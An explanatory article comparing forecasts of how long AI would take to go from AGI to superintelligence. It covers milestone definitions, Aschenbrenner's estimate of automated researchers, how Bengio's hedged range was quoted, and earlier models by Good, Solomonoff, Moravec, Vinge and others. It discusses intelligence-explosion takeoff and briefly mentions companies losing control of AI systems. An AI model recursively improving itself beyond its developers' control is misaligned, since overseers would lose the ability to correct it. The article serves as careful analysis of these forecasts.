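# How long from AGI to superintelligence? Estimates from months to decades and what they rest on

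## What is being timed between AGI and superintelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) at about human level across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive and, separately, about how long ASI will take to follow. ASI might come almost at once, or only after another generation of research.

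Published estimates of the time from AGI to superintelligence run from days to several decades. Much of the spread arises because forecasters choose different milestones for the start and end of the interval. They also disagree about how much AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, is near the short end. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the contributors, AI in the scenario passes human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the change will be explosive, over months, or slow, over decades.

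People usually call the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it "takeoff", and describe it as fast or slow depending on its length. An intelligence explosion is one way a takeoff could be fast. AI systems would do AI research, the improved systems would do it better, and years of advances would arrive within months or less. A takeoff could also happen without an explosion, if more chips and ordinary human-led research carried AI past human level over a decade or two.

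Many forecasts measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A training method that reaches the same performance with a third of the computation therefore triples effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate its current growth by multiplying three yearly factors: about 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from rising investment and 3 from better algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10 and warn that the true rate could be well above or below that. At tenfold growth, or one order of magnitude, a year, effective compute would increase a thousandfold in three years.

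The time from AGI to ASI depends partly on how much feedback from automated research speeds up progress. Suppose, for illustration only, that ASI needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AGI. At one order of magnitude a year, the step takes four years. If automated research raised the pace to four orders of magnitude a year, it would take one. Nobody has a good way to measure the real distance, because the link between effective compute and ability is poorly understood. Genewein and colleagues point out that if steady gains in ability require exponentially growing compute, progress will be slow even while compute grows rapidly. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it will grow exponentially too.

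### Start lines and finish lines

The DeepMind report sets a low bar for AGI and a very high one for ASI. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI must be superhuman across virtually all domains of human activity, which rules out a program such as AlphaGo that is superhuman at one game. They also compare ASI with organisations, such as a large corporation or an entire research field, rather than with individuals. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner, in about a year.

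The human experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010. Better tools let people do more, so without this limit the human standard would rise as technology improved. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match any ASI by building one and giving it the problem.

These two lines are far apart. A system that performed only at expert level across a broad set of tasks would fall between them, and Genewein and colleagues remark that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Other people start timing from around that level. The AI company Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this as the company's AGI forecast. Measuring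 from that point excludes the time it takes AI to get from the median person's level to a Nobel laureate's.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, largely drops the word AGI and defines narrower milestones, each with its own test. One is the Automated Coder (AC), which can replace an AI project's whole coding staff. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe this as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without AI in coding.

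A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and development. Besides writing the code, it chooses research directions, selects experiments and learns from the results as well as the best human researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) again describes the milestone through a company's choice. The company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The formal definitions also limit an AC to 5% of the company's computing power and a SAR to 1%, so a system that needed more would not qualify.

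The later milestones concern work in general. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at almost every kind of mental work. To qualify, it must be able to automate 95% of current remote jobs in the US, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It only has to automate any tenth of those jobs at a time, using no more than half of the country's AI computing power.

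In the same scheme, ASI's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. The AI Futures Project measures these leads in standard deviations. It asks what percentile the AI would reach in an imaginary, infinitely large human population, then converts that percentile into a distance from the median. If the best human is *s* above the median, ASI is 3*s* above it. For example, if the best human is five standard deviations above the median, about one person in 3.5 million, ASI would be fifteen above it, a level no real population would contain.

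| Milestone | Source | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Genewein and colleagues | Match the median human on most cognitive tasks |
| AC | AI Futures Project | Replace an AI project's whole coding staff |
| SAR | AI Futures Project | Fully automate AI research and development |
| TED-AI | AI Futures Project | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | AI Futures Project | Lead the best human by twice the best human's lead over the median professional |
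| ASI | Genewein and colleagues | Beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years, in much less time |

The two definitions of ASI differ in what they measure as well as in how much capability they require. The AI Futures test concerns how well the system does each job, while the DeepMind comparison concerns what an organisation can achieve, and a single ASI in that sense may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than before, would fall short of the step from AGI to ASI. On that view, enough chips might be sufficient to reach ASI even if no single copy were smarter than a person. The same copies would probably fail the AI Futures test unless working together greatly raised the quality of each job. A forecaster who expects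 plentiful chips and scarce new ideas could therefore give an early date for ASI by the DeepMind definition and a late one by the AI Futures definition.

Nobody could run the comparison that the DeepMind line also depends on, because it would occupy tens of thousands of experts for ten years. Genewein and colleagues concede that such a benchmark is completely impractical and that people may not easily recognise ASI when they have it. Any date for when AI crosses the line will therefore rest on judgement, probably after the fact.

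### One history, several durations

A hypothetical timeline shows how much the choice of start and end points matters. Suppose that weak AGI arrives in January 2028 and ASI, as AI Futures defines it, arrives in January 2032. Weak AGI here means a system that passes a modest fixed set of tests, as in one question on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The other milestones arrive on the dates below.

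| Start of the clock | Invented date | Time to ASI in January 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | January 2028 | 4 years |
| AC | January 2029 | 3 years |
| SAR | January 2030 | 2 years |
| TED-AI | July 2030 | 1.5 years |

None of these dates is a forecast. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

Four analysts could agree on every event in this history and still publish four different durations because they start from different milestones. Using different definitions of superintelligence widens the range further. An analyst who counts TED-AI as superintelligence gets two and a half years from weak AGI, but only six months from SAR. Differences in definition alone can therefore produce estimates from six months to four years, a factor of eight, for the same sequence of events.

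Apparent agreement can also mislead. If one person expects two years from weak AGI to ASI and another expects two years from SAR to ASI, the first expects a much faster climb. Subtracting one source's AGI date from another's ASI date is also risky. If the AGI date refers to Nobel-level ability and the ASI date to something only a little above expert level, the difference may be close to zero or even negative, and it doesn't measure the pace of progress.

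Common definitions would narrow the range of estimates but not eliminate it. Even with the milestones held fixed, simulations with the AI Futures Model vary widely. In some, the takeoff from SAR to ASI takes months, while in others the intelligence explosion fizzles out and reaching ASI requires more computing power. That part of the spread reflects real disagreement about the feedback assumptions.

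### Uneven abilities

Real systems are unlikely to supply dates as tidy as those in the invented history, because AI abilities do not rise together. Mathematics is the clearest case. Genewein and colleagues list among current AI's achievements a proof by OpenAI's system about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. In *AI #196*, an issue of his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. If that result stands, AI has contributed to something that generations of specialists could not do. Yet Mowshowitz judges in the same issue that AI remains remarkably bad at writing.

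Genewein and colleagues name other weaknesses that are closer to everyday work: continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training), very long tasks that require a system to keep track of a lot of material, and robust planning. New models also don't always improve in every respect. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra gained intelligence but became less useful in many ways, though this is one user's impression and not a measurement.

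With such a profile, there is no single answer to whether AI has reached human level. Genewein and colleagues infer that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks, since current models are superhuman in many respects and lack only generality. The date of AGI then depends on when the lagging skills reach human level, by which time the leading skills may have been far above it for years.

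AGI in their sense requires median human performance on *most* tasks, while ASI requires superhuman performance on *virtually all* of them. A few skills that improve slowly could therefore delay ASI for years without delaying AGI, even if the typical skill moves through the human range quickly.

Averaging an agent's performance over all tasks would give a single date. Genewein and colleagues use one such average, the Legg-Hutter score, as a theoretical reference point. It covers every task that a computer could in principle pose and gives more weight to simpler ones. Nobody can compute it exactly, so it cannot date a milestone in practice. It would also hide the unevenness, since two systems with similar scores may be good at almost entirely different things.

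Tying a milestone to a decision works better. A company considering replacing its programmers must weigh the system's strengths and weaknesses together, and an AC may be very bad at unrelated work such as writing novels. The approach is weaker for the later milestones. The AI Futures Model chiefly tracks ability at AI research, and the AI Futures Project calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough. That alone makes the model's dates for TED-AI and ASI less trustworthy than its dates for AC and SAR.

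Benchmarks also distort the timing. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that they favour tasks a computer can mark as passed or failed over messier ordinary work. It cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter pieces of real research than one would expect from tests by METR, an organisation that rates AI by the length of task it can complete. If Naam is right, AGI defined by benchmarks arrives earlier than AGI defined by jobs, and the measured time to ASI is longer by the difference.

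### Capability and its effects

All of these milestones concern what a system can do. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi in November 2026, distinguishes the time until some AI system has a particular capability from the time until AI affects the physical world. He treats the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice, as a third date.

A system passes the TED-AI test if it *could* automate 95% of remote jobs, given resources and preparation. A laboratory might therefore have such a system while people still did all of those jobs.

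Physical processes also add delay. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments on living organisms, economies or the weather must run in real time when simulations aren't precise enough, and that building things takes time and energy no matter how intelligent the designer is. A superintelligence might propose a new drug in minutes, then have to wait months to learn how patients respond.

Large effects could also come early, without superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. If that continued, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Employers could then automate much mental work with abilities AI already has, even if AGI were still some way off.

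## What did Yoshua Bengio say, and what does "months to years" rest on?

People often cite Yoshua Bengio for the view that superintelligence would follow AGI within months to years. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He reports the range as other people's estimate in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a short paper he wrote for the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, in October 2024.

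### The Aspen Institute paper

Bengio describes AGI as human-level capability across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills. He writes that many leading researchers think it could be as little as a few years or a decade away. He then imagines a system as good at AI research as the top few researchers in a laboratory. Training such a system takes tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. After training, the same hardware can run many copies at once, which Bengio estimates are equivalent to hundreds of thousands of automated workers. If this happened, the transition from AGI to superintelligence could be fast, "ranging from a few months to a few years according to some experts".

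He hedges the claim. He writes only that a short transition *could* follow if the scenario comes true, and he attributes the figures to "some experts". He then adds that there is no guarantee that such possibilities will materialise, since the pace and direction of AI depend on political decisions and future scientific advances. He is writing to persuade governments to prepare, and even to readers who think a catastrophe unlikely he recommends caution, which one can exercise without expecting a fast transition.

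Bengio's range starts at AGI, but his mechanism needs a system that matches the best AI researchers, which is close to the Superhuman AI Researcher in the AI Futures Model. A system could reach human level on most tasks and still fall short of that, so the period he estimates could begin before the mechanism starts working.

Bengio's note for "some experts" cites only Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. The Aspen paper also cites an international scientific report on AI safety and a survey of nearly 3,000 machine-learning authors, but for other points.

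*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, by his account for seeking outside feedback on a safety research document. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays. He therefore wrote with some inside knowledge and a financial interest in the subject, so readers have reason to check which of his numbers others can verify.

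### From 100 million researchers to superintelligence

Bengio's range probably comes from a sentence in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second essay in Aschenbrenner's series. Aschenbrenner mainly expects the step from fully automated AI researchers to vastly superhuman systems to take about a year, but says it could take as little as a few months or, at most, a few years. Bengio kept the ends of this range but omitted the one-year estimate. He also wrote "AGI" where the sentence refers to fully automated researchers, though Aschenbrenner often treats the two as the same thing.

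Aschenbrenner first estimates how many automated researchers AI companies could run. He expects the companies to have tens of millions of GPUs by 2027, counted in units of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. An A100 costs about $1 an hour. At the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, $1 bought about 33,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. If each chip produces a dollar's worth of tokens an hour, 30 million chips produce about a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour equals the thinking of about 170 million people working day and night. He rounds this up to 200 million and reserves half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million automated researchers.

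Aschenbrenner's figure is several hundred times Bengio's because he counts an entire future fleet of chips, while Bengio counts only the chips that trained one system. They assume similar output from each chip. Aschenbrenner's numbers work out to five or six workers per GPU, and Bengio's to about ten.

The automated researchers could also work faster than people. Aschenbrenner uses an estimate by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a company can exchange *k*³ parallel copies of a model for one copy that runs *k*² times faster. With *k* = 5, the company gives up 125 copies for one that is 25 times as fast, so it loses four-fifths of the total thinking but gets each answer much sooner. From this, Aschenbrenner suggests that a company could run a million researchers at about 100 times human speed. He expects better algorithms to bring the whole 100 million up to that speed soon afterwards.

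Better algorithms have been increasing effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, the same roughly threefold rate that Genewein and colleagues use. At that pace, they would add five orders of magnitude in a decade. Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers could make a decade's progress in a year. He considers this tenfold speedup conservative, because the research effort would have grown about a millionfold from the few hundred people at a leading laboratory.

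The final step is to estimate how much intelligence the efficiency gain would add. Five orders of magnitude is about the size of the scale-up from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to GPT-4 in 2023. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He thinks another jump of that size, starting from an AI as good as the best researchers, would produce superintelligence.

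### The bottlenecks he concedes

Aschenbrenner regards computing power for experiments as the most important bottleneck. The new researchers would have no more of it than the old ones, so he doesn't claim that a million times more research effort would make progress a million times faster. But he argues that they could use it at least ten times as effectively. They could test ideas on small models first, as people already do. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took only a few days to train on eight GPUs. They could also check every line of code before running an experiment. And by reading the whole literature and learning from every earlier result, they could get better at judging which experiments are worth running.

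The objection that Aschenbrenner finds most compelling comes from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies. Bradbury thinks this is because they lack computing power, and that the same shortage would hold back automated researchers. Aschenbrenner replies that the number of comparably good academics is probably in the thousands, that most of them worked on other problems until recently, and that they don't know what the companies know. He also points out that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI, but didn't make much faster progress. These replies weaken Bradbury's example, but they don't show how much an extra million researchers would add if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

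Another concession is that the last tenth of an AI researcher's job may be especially hard to automate. People would then remain a bottleneck while machines did everything else. Aschenbrenner's slower timeline has three stages:

| Period | State of automation | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Near-replacement for engineers, with blind spots | 1.5 to 2 times normal |
| 2027–28 | More than 90% of research automated | At least 3 times |
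| 2028–29 | Full automation, then superintelligence | At least 10 times |

This path still takes about a year from full automation and two or three years from the first system that could nearly replace an engineer, so the estimate depends on the starting point even within Aschenbrenner's own account.

Aschenbrenner also accepts that ideas get harder to find. Progress would still sustain itself if each further tenfold gain in efficiency took less than ten times the previous research effort. At half an order of magnitude a year, efficiency improves a hundredfold in four years, and he guesses that the effective research staff at a leading laboratory grew about tenfold over such a period. If efficiency gains let a company run proportionally more automated researchers, a hundredfold gain would supply a hundred times as many, while the next hundredfold gain would need only ten times as many. Even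 if progress didn't sustain itself, he argues, the one-off jump from hundreds of researchers to 100 million would probably deliver several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains before its effect faded.

Efficiency gains must have a limit. Aschenbrenner notes that a gain of 25 orders of magnitude would be impossible, since someone could then train GPT-4 with fewer than about ten arithmetic operations. He thinks five are achievable because the last decade produced about that many and current methods are crude. Large training runs take months, so he expects a company to do only a few of them during the year, or to use one of its five orders of magnitude to finish a run in days.

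### Measured inputs and guesses

The firmest of these numbers is the rate of algorithmic progress. Aschenbrenner takes it from research on ImageNet, a public test of image recognition, in the preceding essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. Between 2012 and 2021, the computation needed to reach a given score fell by about half an order of magnitude a year. The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models from 2012 to 2023. Aschenbrenner warns that the language-model estimate has wider error bars and that the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their gains.

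Much of the rest is extrapolation or judgement.

| Input | Aschenbrenner's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 0.5 orders of magnitude a year | Measured for images; estimated for language models |
| GPUs in 2027 | Tens of millions | Extrapolated from investment trends |
| Speed of human thought | 100 tokens a minute | Rough assumption |
| Growth of a laboratory's research staff | Tenfold in four years | Guess |
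| Effect of automation on research speed | Tenfold | Judgement |
| Effect of five orders of magnitude on ability | From top researcher to superintelligence | Analogy with earlier models |

Newer figures allow a partial check. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio also signed, uses an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every four and a half months. That is about sixfold a year, twice Aschenbrenner's rate. If the estimate is right, his measured input was too low, and five orders of magnitude represent a little over six years of ordinary progress instead of ten.

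Aschenbrenner's headcount looks less cautious. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate on the order of ten trillion tokens a day, close to what Aschenbrenner's fleet would produce after he sets half aside. But they count more tokens per researcher. On a test of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, whereas Aschenbrenner's assumption gives 48,000 for an eight-hour day. Chan and colleagues therefore get about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. Their estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

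A headcount of 20 million instead of 100 million would not weaken the argument much, because Aschenbrenner already expects computing power to be the main constraint. The tenfold speed-up matters far more. If ASI needs five orders of magnitude of progress and the usual pace is half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold speed-up gets there in one year. A threefold speed-up takes more than three years, and a thirtyfold one takes four months. Changing the speed-up by a factor of three in either direction is therefore enough to produce the whole range from "a few months" to "a few years".

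Aschenbrenner offers no experiment that measures this factor. He reports that colleagues at AI laboratories thought most projects could use three to ten times less computing power if researchers avoided bugs and chose experiments well. He also observes that some researchers achieve ten times as much as others with the same resources. Because these opinions come from people who know the work, they make a tenfold gain believable, but they don't show how much of it would remain once millions of automated researchers were competing for the same chips.

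His case for self-sustaining progress has a related weakness. He credits the hundredfold efficiency gain to a tenfold increase in staff, but by his own account the computing power used to train leading systems also grew about a hundredfold over four years. Some of the gain he credits to staff may have depended on the growing supply of chips, a problem Chan and colleagues warn about in historical estimates generally. If so, progress would be slower with a fixed supply.

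The last row of the table is the weakest because the distance to superintelligence is unknown. If it were ten orders of magnitude instead of five, every duration above would double.

The "some experts" in Bengio's note are therefore one person, Aschenbrenner, whose estimate reflects his uncertainty about two quantities that nobody had measured. Aschenbrenner does cite work by Tom Davidson, Carl Shulman and Epoch AI that reached similar conclusions about returns to research. He also writes that many senior scientists at AI laboratories find a rapid intelligence explosion plausible, but he doesn't name them or give their estimates.

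### How the range became Bengio's own

Summaries can easily lose Bengio's hedges. CloudWalk's *Progress Towards AGI and ASI* (2025), a company web page labelled "AI generated", lists Bengio among experts on the speed of the transition and gives his view as "within months to years if AI begins self-improving". This keeps the condition but omits his attribution to "some experts" and his warning that none of this may happen. The page keeps his attribution to other researchers for the arrival of AGI, but a reader who sees only the line on superintelligence would take it as a forecast by a Turing Award winner.

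Bengio doesn't forecast the time between AGI and ASI in his later statements either. In slides for a European conference on financial risk, *The future of AI* (2025), he calls ASI the "next step" after AGI without saying how long it would take. He does calculate that AI agents will reach human level within five years if the length of task they can complete keeps doubling every seven months. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he makes the same extrapolation but cautions that "nobody has a crystal ball" and that the trend covers one family of tasks.

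The 2025 slides also define AGI more strictly than the 2024 Aspen paper did, as at least human level on *all* cognitive tasks rather than on a broad spectrum of them. The stricter definition puts AGI closer to ASI, so the 2024 range covers a larger gap than the one between AGI and ASI in the slides.

By early 2026 Bengio was questioning whether the period from AGI to superintelligence would have a recognisable start. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he said at the India AI Impact Summit that the idea of an "AGI moment" may not apply if AI stays very good at many complex tasks and bad at many simple ones. Dangerous abilities could then appear before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

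Bengio also predicted that major risks from AI could appear in five to ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. He was counting from the interview, in October 2025, so the figure isn't an estimate of the time from AGI to ASI. In September 2026 he spoke again about AI companies losing control of their systems, according to Diena.lt's *Vienas iš dirbtinio intelekto kūrėjų*. That Lithuanian news report contains no estimate of the transition either.

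In none of these statements does Bengio give a duration of his own for the step from AGI to ASI.

### The joint paper of September 2026

The paper by Chan and colleagues is the fullest account of an intelligence explosion that Bengio has co-authored. Its 22 authors also include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They too describe years of advances compressed into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

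The Aspen paper's mechanism was a sudden increase in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues add the feedback loop, which keeps the workforce growing. They write that if research were fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply that workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

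They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Studies of past AI progress suggest that automated research could grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In one calculation, which ignores other bottlenecks, AI progress becomes ten times faster after about a year and a half. It is unclear whether a shortage of computing power would prevent this. They judge that productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

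Their agreement with Aschenbrenner is some evidence for the claim, but it isn't independent confirmation. Davidson, whose work Aschenbrenner cited in 2024, is one of the 22 authors, and both arguments depend on a small body of research about the returns to research effort. People at OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop advanced AI, also back the idea, but both companies have a commercial interest in the belief that their systems will soon be very powerful.

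"Years into months" is a rate of progress, so it tells us how long going from AGI to ASI would take only if we also know the size of the gap between them. If automated research makes a year's worth of today's progress every month, a gap of three years at today's pace would take three months to close, and a gap of thirty years would take two and a half years, provided the faster pace lasts that long. Chan and colleagues don't estimate the gap, and they describe the size and duration of any speed-up as uncertain.

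## Where did the older estimates, from hours to decades, come from?

In the early 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe. Later writers gave figures for how long it would take. A few calculated their figures from assumptions about hardware prices. Others picked a number to convey how sudden the change might feel, and readers have since quoted some of those numbers as forecasts.

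### An explosion without a duration

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, usually dated to 1965) describes a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could set off the feedback loop, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but he didn't estimate how long the explosion would take.

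Good had described the steps in more detail a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, engineers could probably build one with the potential of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, one with the potential of a baby Newton or better. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good therefore thought the step past human level would add little to the cost, which suggests that it would be quick, but not how quick. By "explosive" he meant only faster than any science had ever developed. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

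Good considered the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling but thought it unlikely. An editor of the book raised a different objection, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even an excellent artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a very long time.

### Machines that speed up their own hardware

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, calculated that the step would take about two decades. He started from a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in a few fields, such as mathematics and science. He thought it would take about ten years to build ten thousand copies, enough to match the world's computer scientists. Hardware prices were halving every four years or so, and copying a trained machine would cost very little. Reaching many times the capacity of the computer science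 community would take about 11 more years. This endpoint is defined by comparison with a group of people, as in the DeepMind definition of ASI.

The 11 years come from two equations. Solomonoff wrote *c* for the size of the research community, counting people and machines, *x* for the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* for yearly spending on artificial researchers. Both *c* and *x* start at 1.

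d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff set *A* to 0.1733, which halves the price every four years if the community stays at its original size. Together the equations give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*, and for any positive *R* the community becomes infinite in a finite time.

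That time depends on the budget. It is 4.6 years if a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the human community has (*R* = 1), 11.1 years with a tenth of that budget, and 21.5 years with a hundredth. Solomonoff used the middle case because he expected ten thousand machines to cost $100 million by about 2025 and assumed that $10 million a year would be spent. Most of the growth in that case comes at the end. On his equations, the community takes a little over five years to double and about ten years to grow tenfold, but only one more year to reach a hundredfold.

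Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and claimed only a hundredfold increase. He acknowledged that prices had kept falling because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that he was relying on faith that more would be discovered. In an afterthought, he wrote that a human-equivalent machine might cost three to ten times more than he had assumed, but that a machine to match the whole community might be smaller, because its parts would communicate far better than scientists do.

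The roboticist Hans Moravec modeled a similar loop, without a timescale, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed. Speed then grows exponentially if people add knowledge at a steady rate, and becomes infinite in finite time if computers add it in proportion to their speed. Moravec scaled all the constants out of his equations, so nobody can convert the result into years. He also thought his main assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect.

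Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) examined how the strength of the feedback affects the timing. He set the growth rate of a quantity equal to the quantity raised to some power. With a power of 2, the quantity reaches infinity after one unit of time. With 1.1 it takes ten units, and with 1.01, a hundred. Getting a date from this model would require knowing the power very precisely.

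Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objected to this kind of modelling in a 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: Hans Moravec*. He argued that anyone can write equations that run to infinity or equations that don't, and that the best guide is the ones that have explained past economic growth. Economists usually assume diminishing returns to each input, such as computers, people or skills, but allow for increasing returns when all of them grow together. For example, if there are two inputs, each with an exponent of 0.6, doubling one raises the rate of progress by about half, while doubling both multiplies it by 2.3. Faster computers would therefore cause runaway growth only if they changed the total from diminishing to increasing returns. The objection still matters because, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recent models of AI research build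 on the same step that Solomonoff and Moravec took.

### The source of the days and hours

Some of the shortest figures come from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He called its arrival "the Singularity" because existing models of the future would stop working. He wrote that if people can build a machine equal to a human, they can surely build a more intelligent one "shortly thereafter", but he gave no figure for how long that would take.

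Vinge's better-known phrase, "a month or two (or a day or two)", comes from his question about what the world will be like that long after a superhuman system has awakened. He answers that we will be in the "Post-Human era". The month or two begins at about the point where the interval from AGI to superintelligence would end, so the phrase is not an estimate of that interval.

Vinge expected a fast transition by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out ideas in their heads. Machines that ran such mental simulations faster still would bring another jump in speed, and might then create their own successors in even less time. But Vinge also separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted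 that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to a human insight. Extra speed alone might produce weak superhumanity within months of AGI but never lead to strong superhumanity.

The estimates of "hours" in later discussions come partly from Vinge (2005), a September talk for Accelerating Change 2005. Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years, from a hard one, which takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and has no obvious warning signs. He gave "Blood Music", a 1983 story by Greg Bear, as an example of a hard takeoff. He considered a hard takeoff plausible and even likely, but his slides include no calculation for the 100-hour figure.

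Several critics had already answered him in the 1998 collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. Hanson considered an engineer, human or machine, that repeatedly works to make itself 1% smarter. If the first improvement takes a month and each later one is equally hard, each takes slightly less time than the last, and an endless series takes only 101 months. If each is 1% harder than the one before, every improvement takes a month. Hanson expected the difficulty to rise because people make the easiest improvements first. He noted that for decades better computers had made chip designers more capable without accelerating progress in chips, because the design work had also become harder.

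Max More, a philosopher, agreed in the same collection that weak superhumanity would probably follow AGI easily, but he doubted that strong superhumanity would. He argued that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't worked out how to raise it, and that even a very fast thinker would have to wait for experiments. He thought enormous gains in intelligence might take "years or decades or even centuries". He had good reasons to doubt a jump within days, but, like Vinge, he didn't base his range on a calculation.

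### Kurzweil's sixteen years

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029, by conversing so well that judges can't tell it from a person. He sets the Singularity in 2045. Readers often take the 16 years between these dates as his estimate of the time from AGI to superintelligence.

Kurzweil expects that in 2045 the machine intelligence created each year will be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was when he wrote, and that people will have merged with much of that technology. He thinks a machine that reaches human level will soon pass it, because it will combine human skills with a computer's speed, memory and ability to share what it learns. If ASI is defined by comparing one system with the best individuals, his forecast implies a date well before 2045.

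Both dates rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which an archived version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* describes as the idea that the speed of technological change itself increases exponentially. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked this kind of extrapolation in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), calling the story of the Singularity simple, dramatic and wrong. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* had made a similar point with a joke. He and his son once worked out when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He wrote that people had plotted population and then energy use in the same way, until the growth of each slowed. Computing power has kept growing past many predicted limits, but that trend doesn't show how much intelligence the added power will produce.

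### One machine or a whole economy

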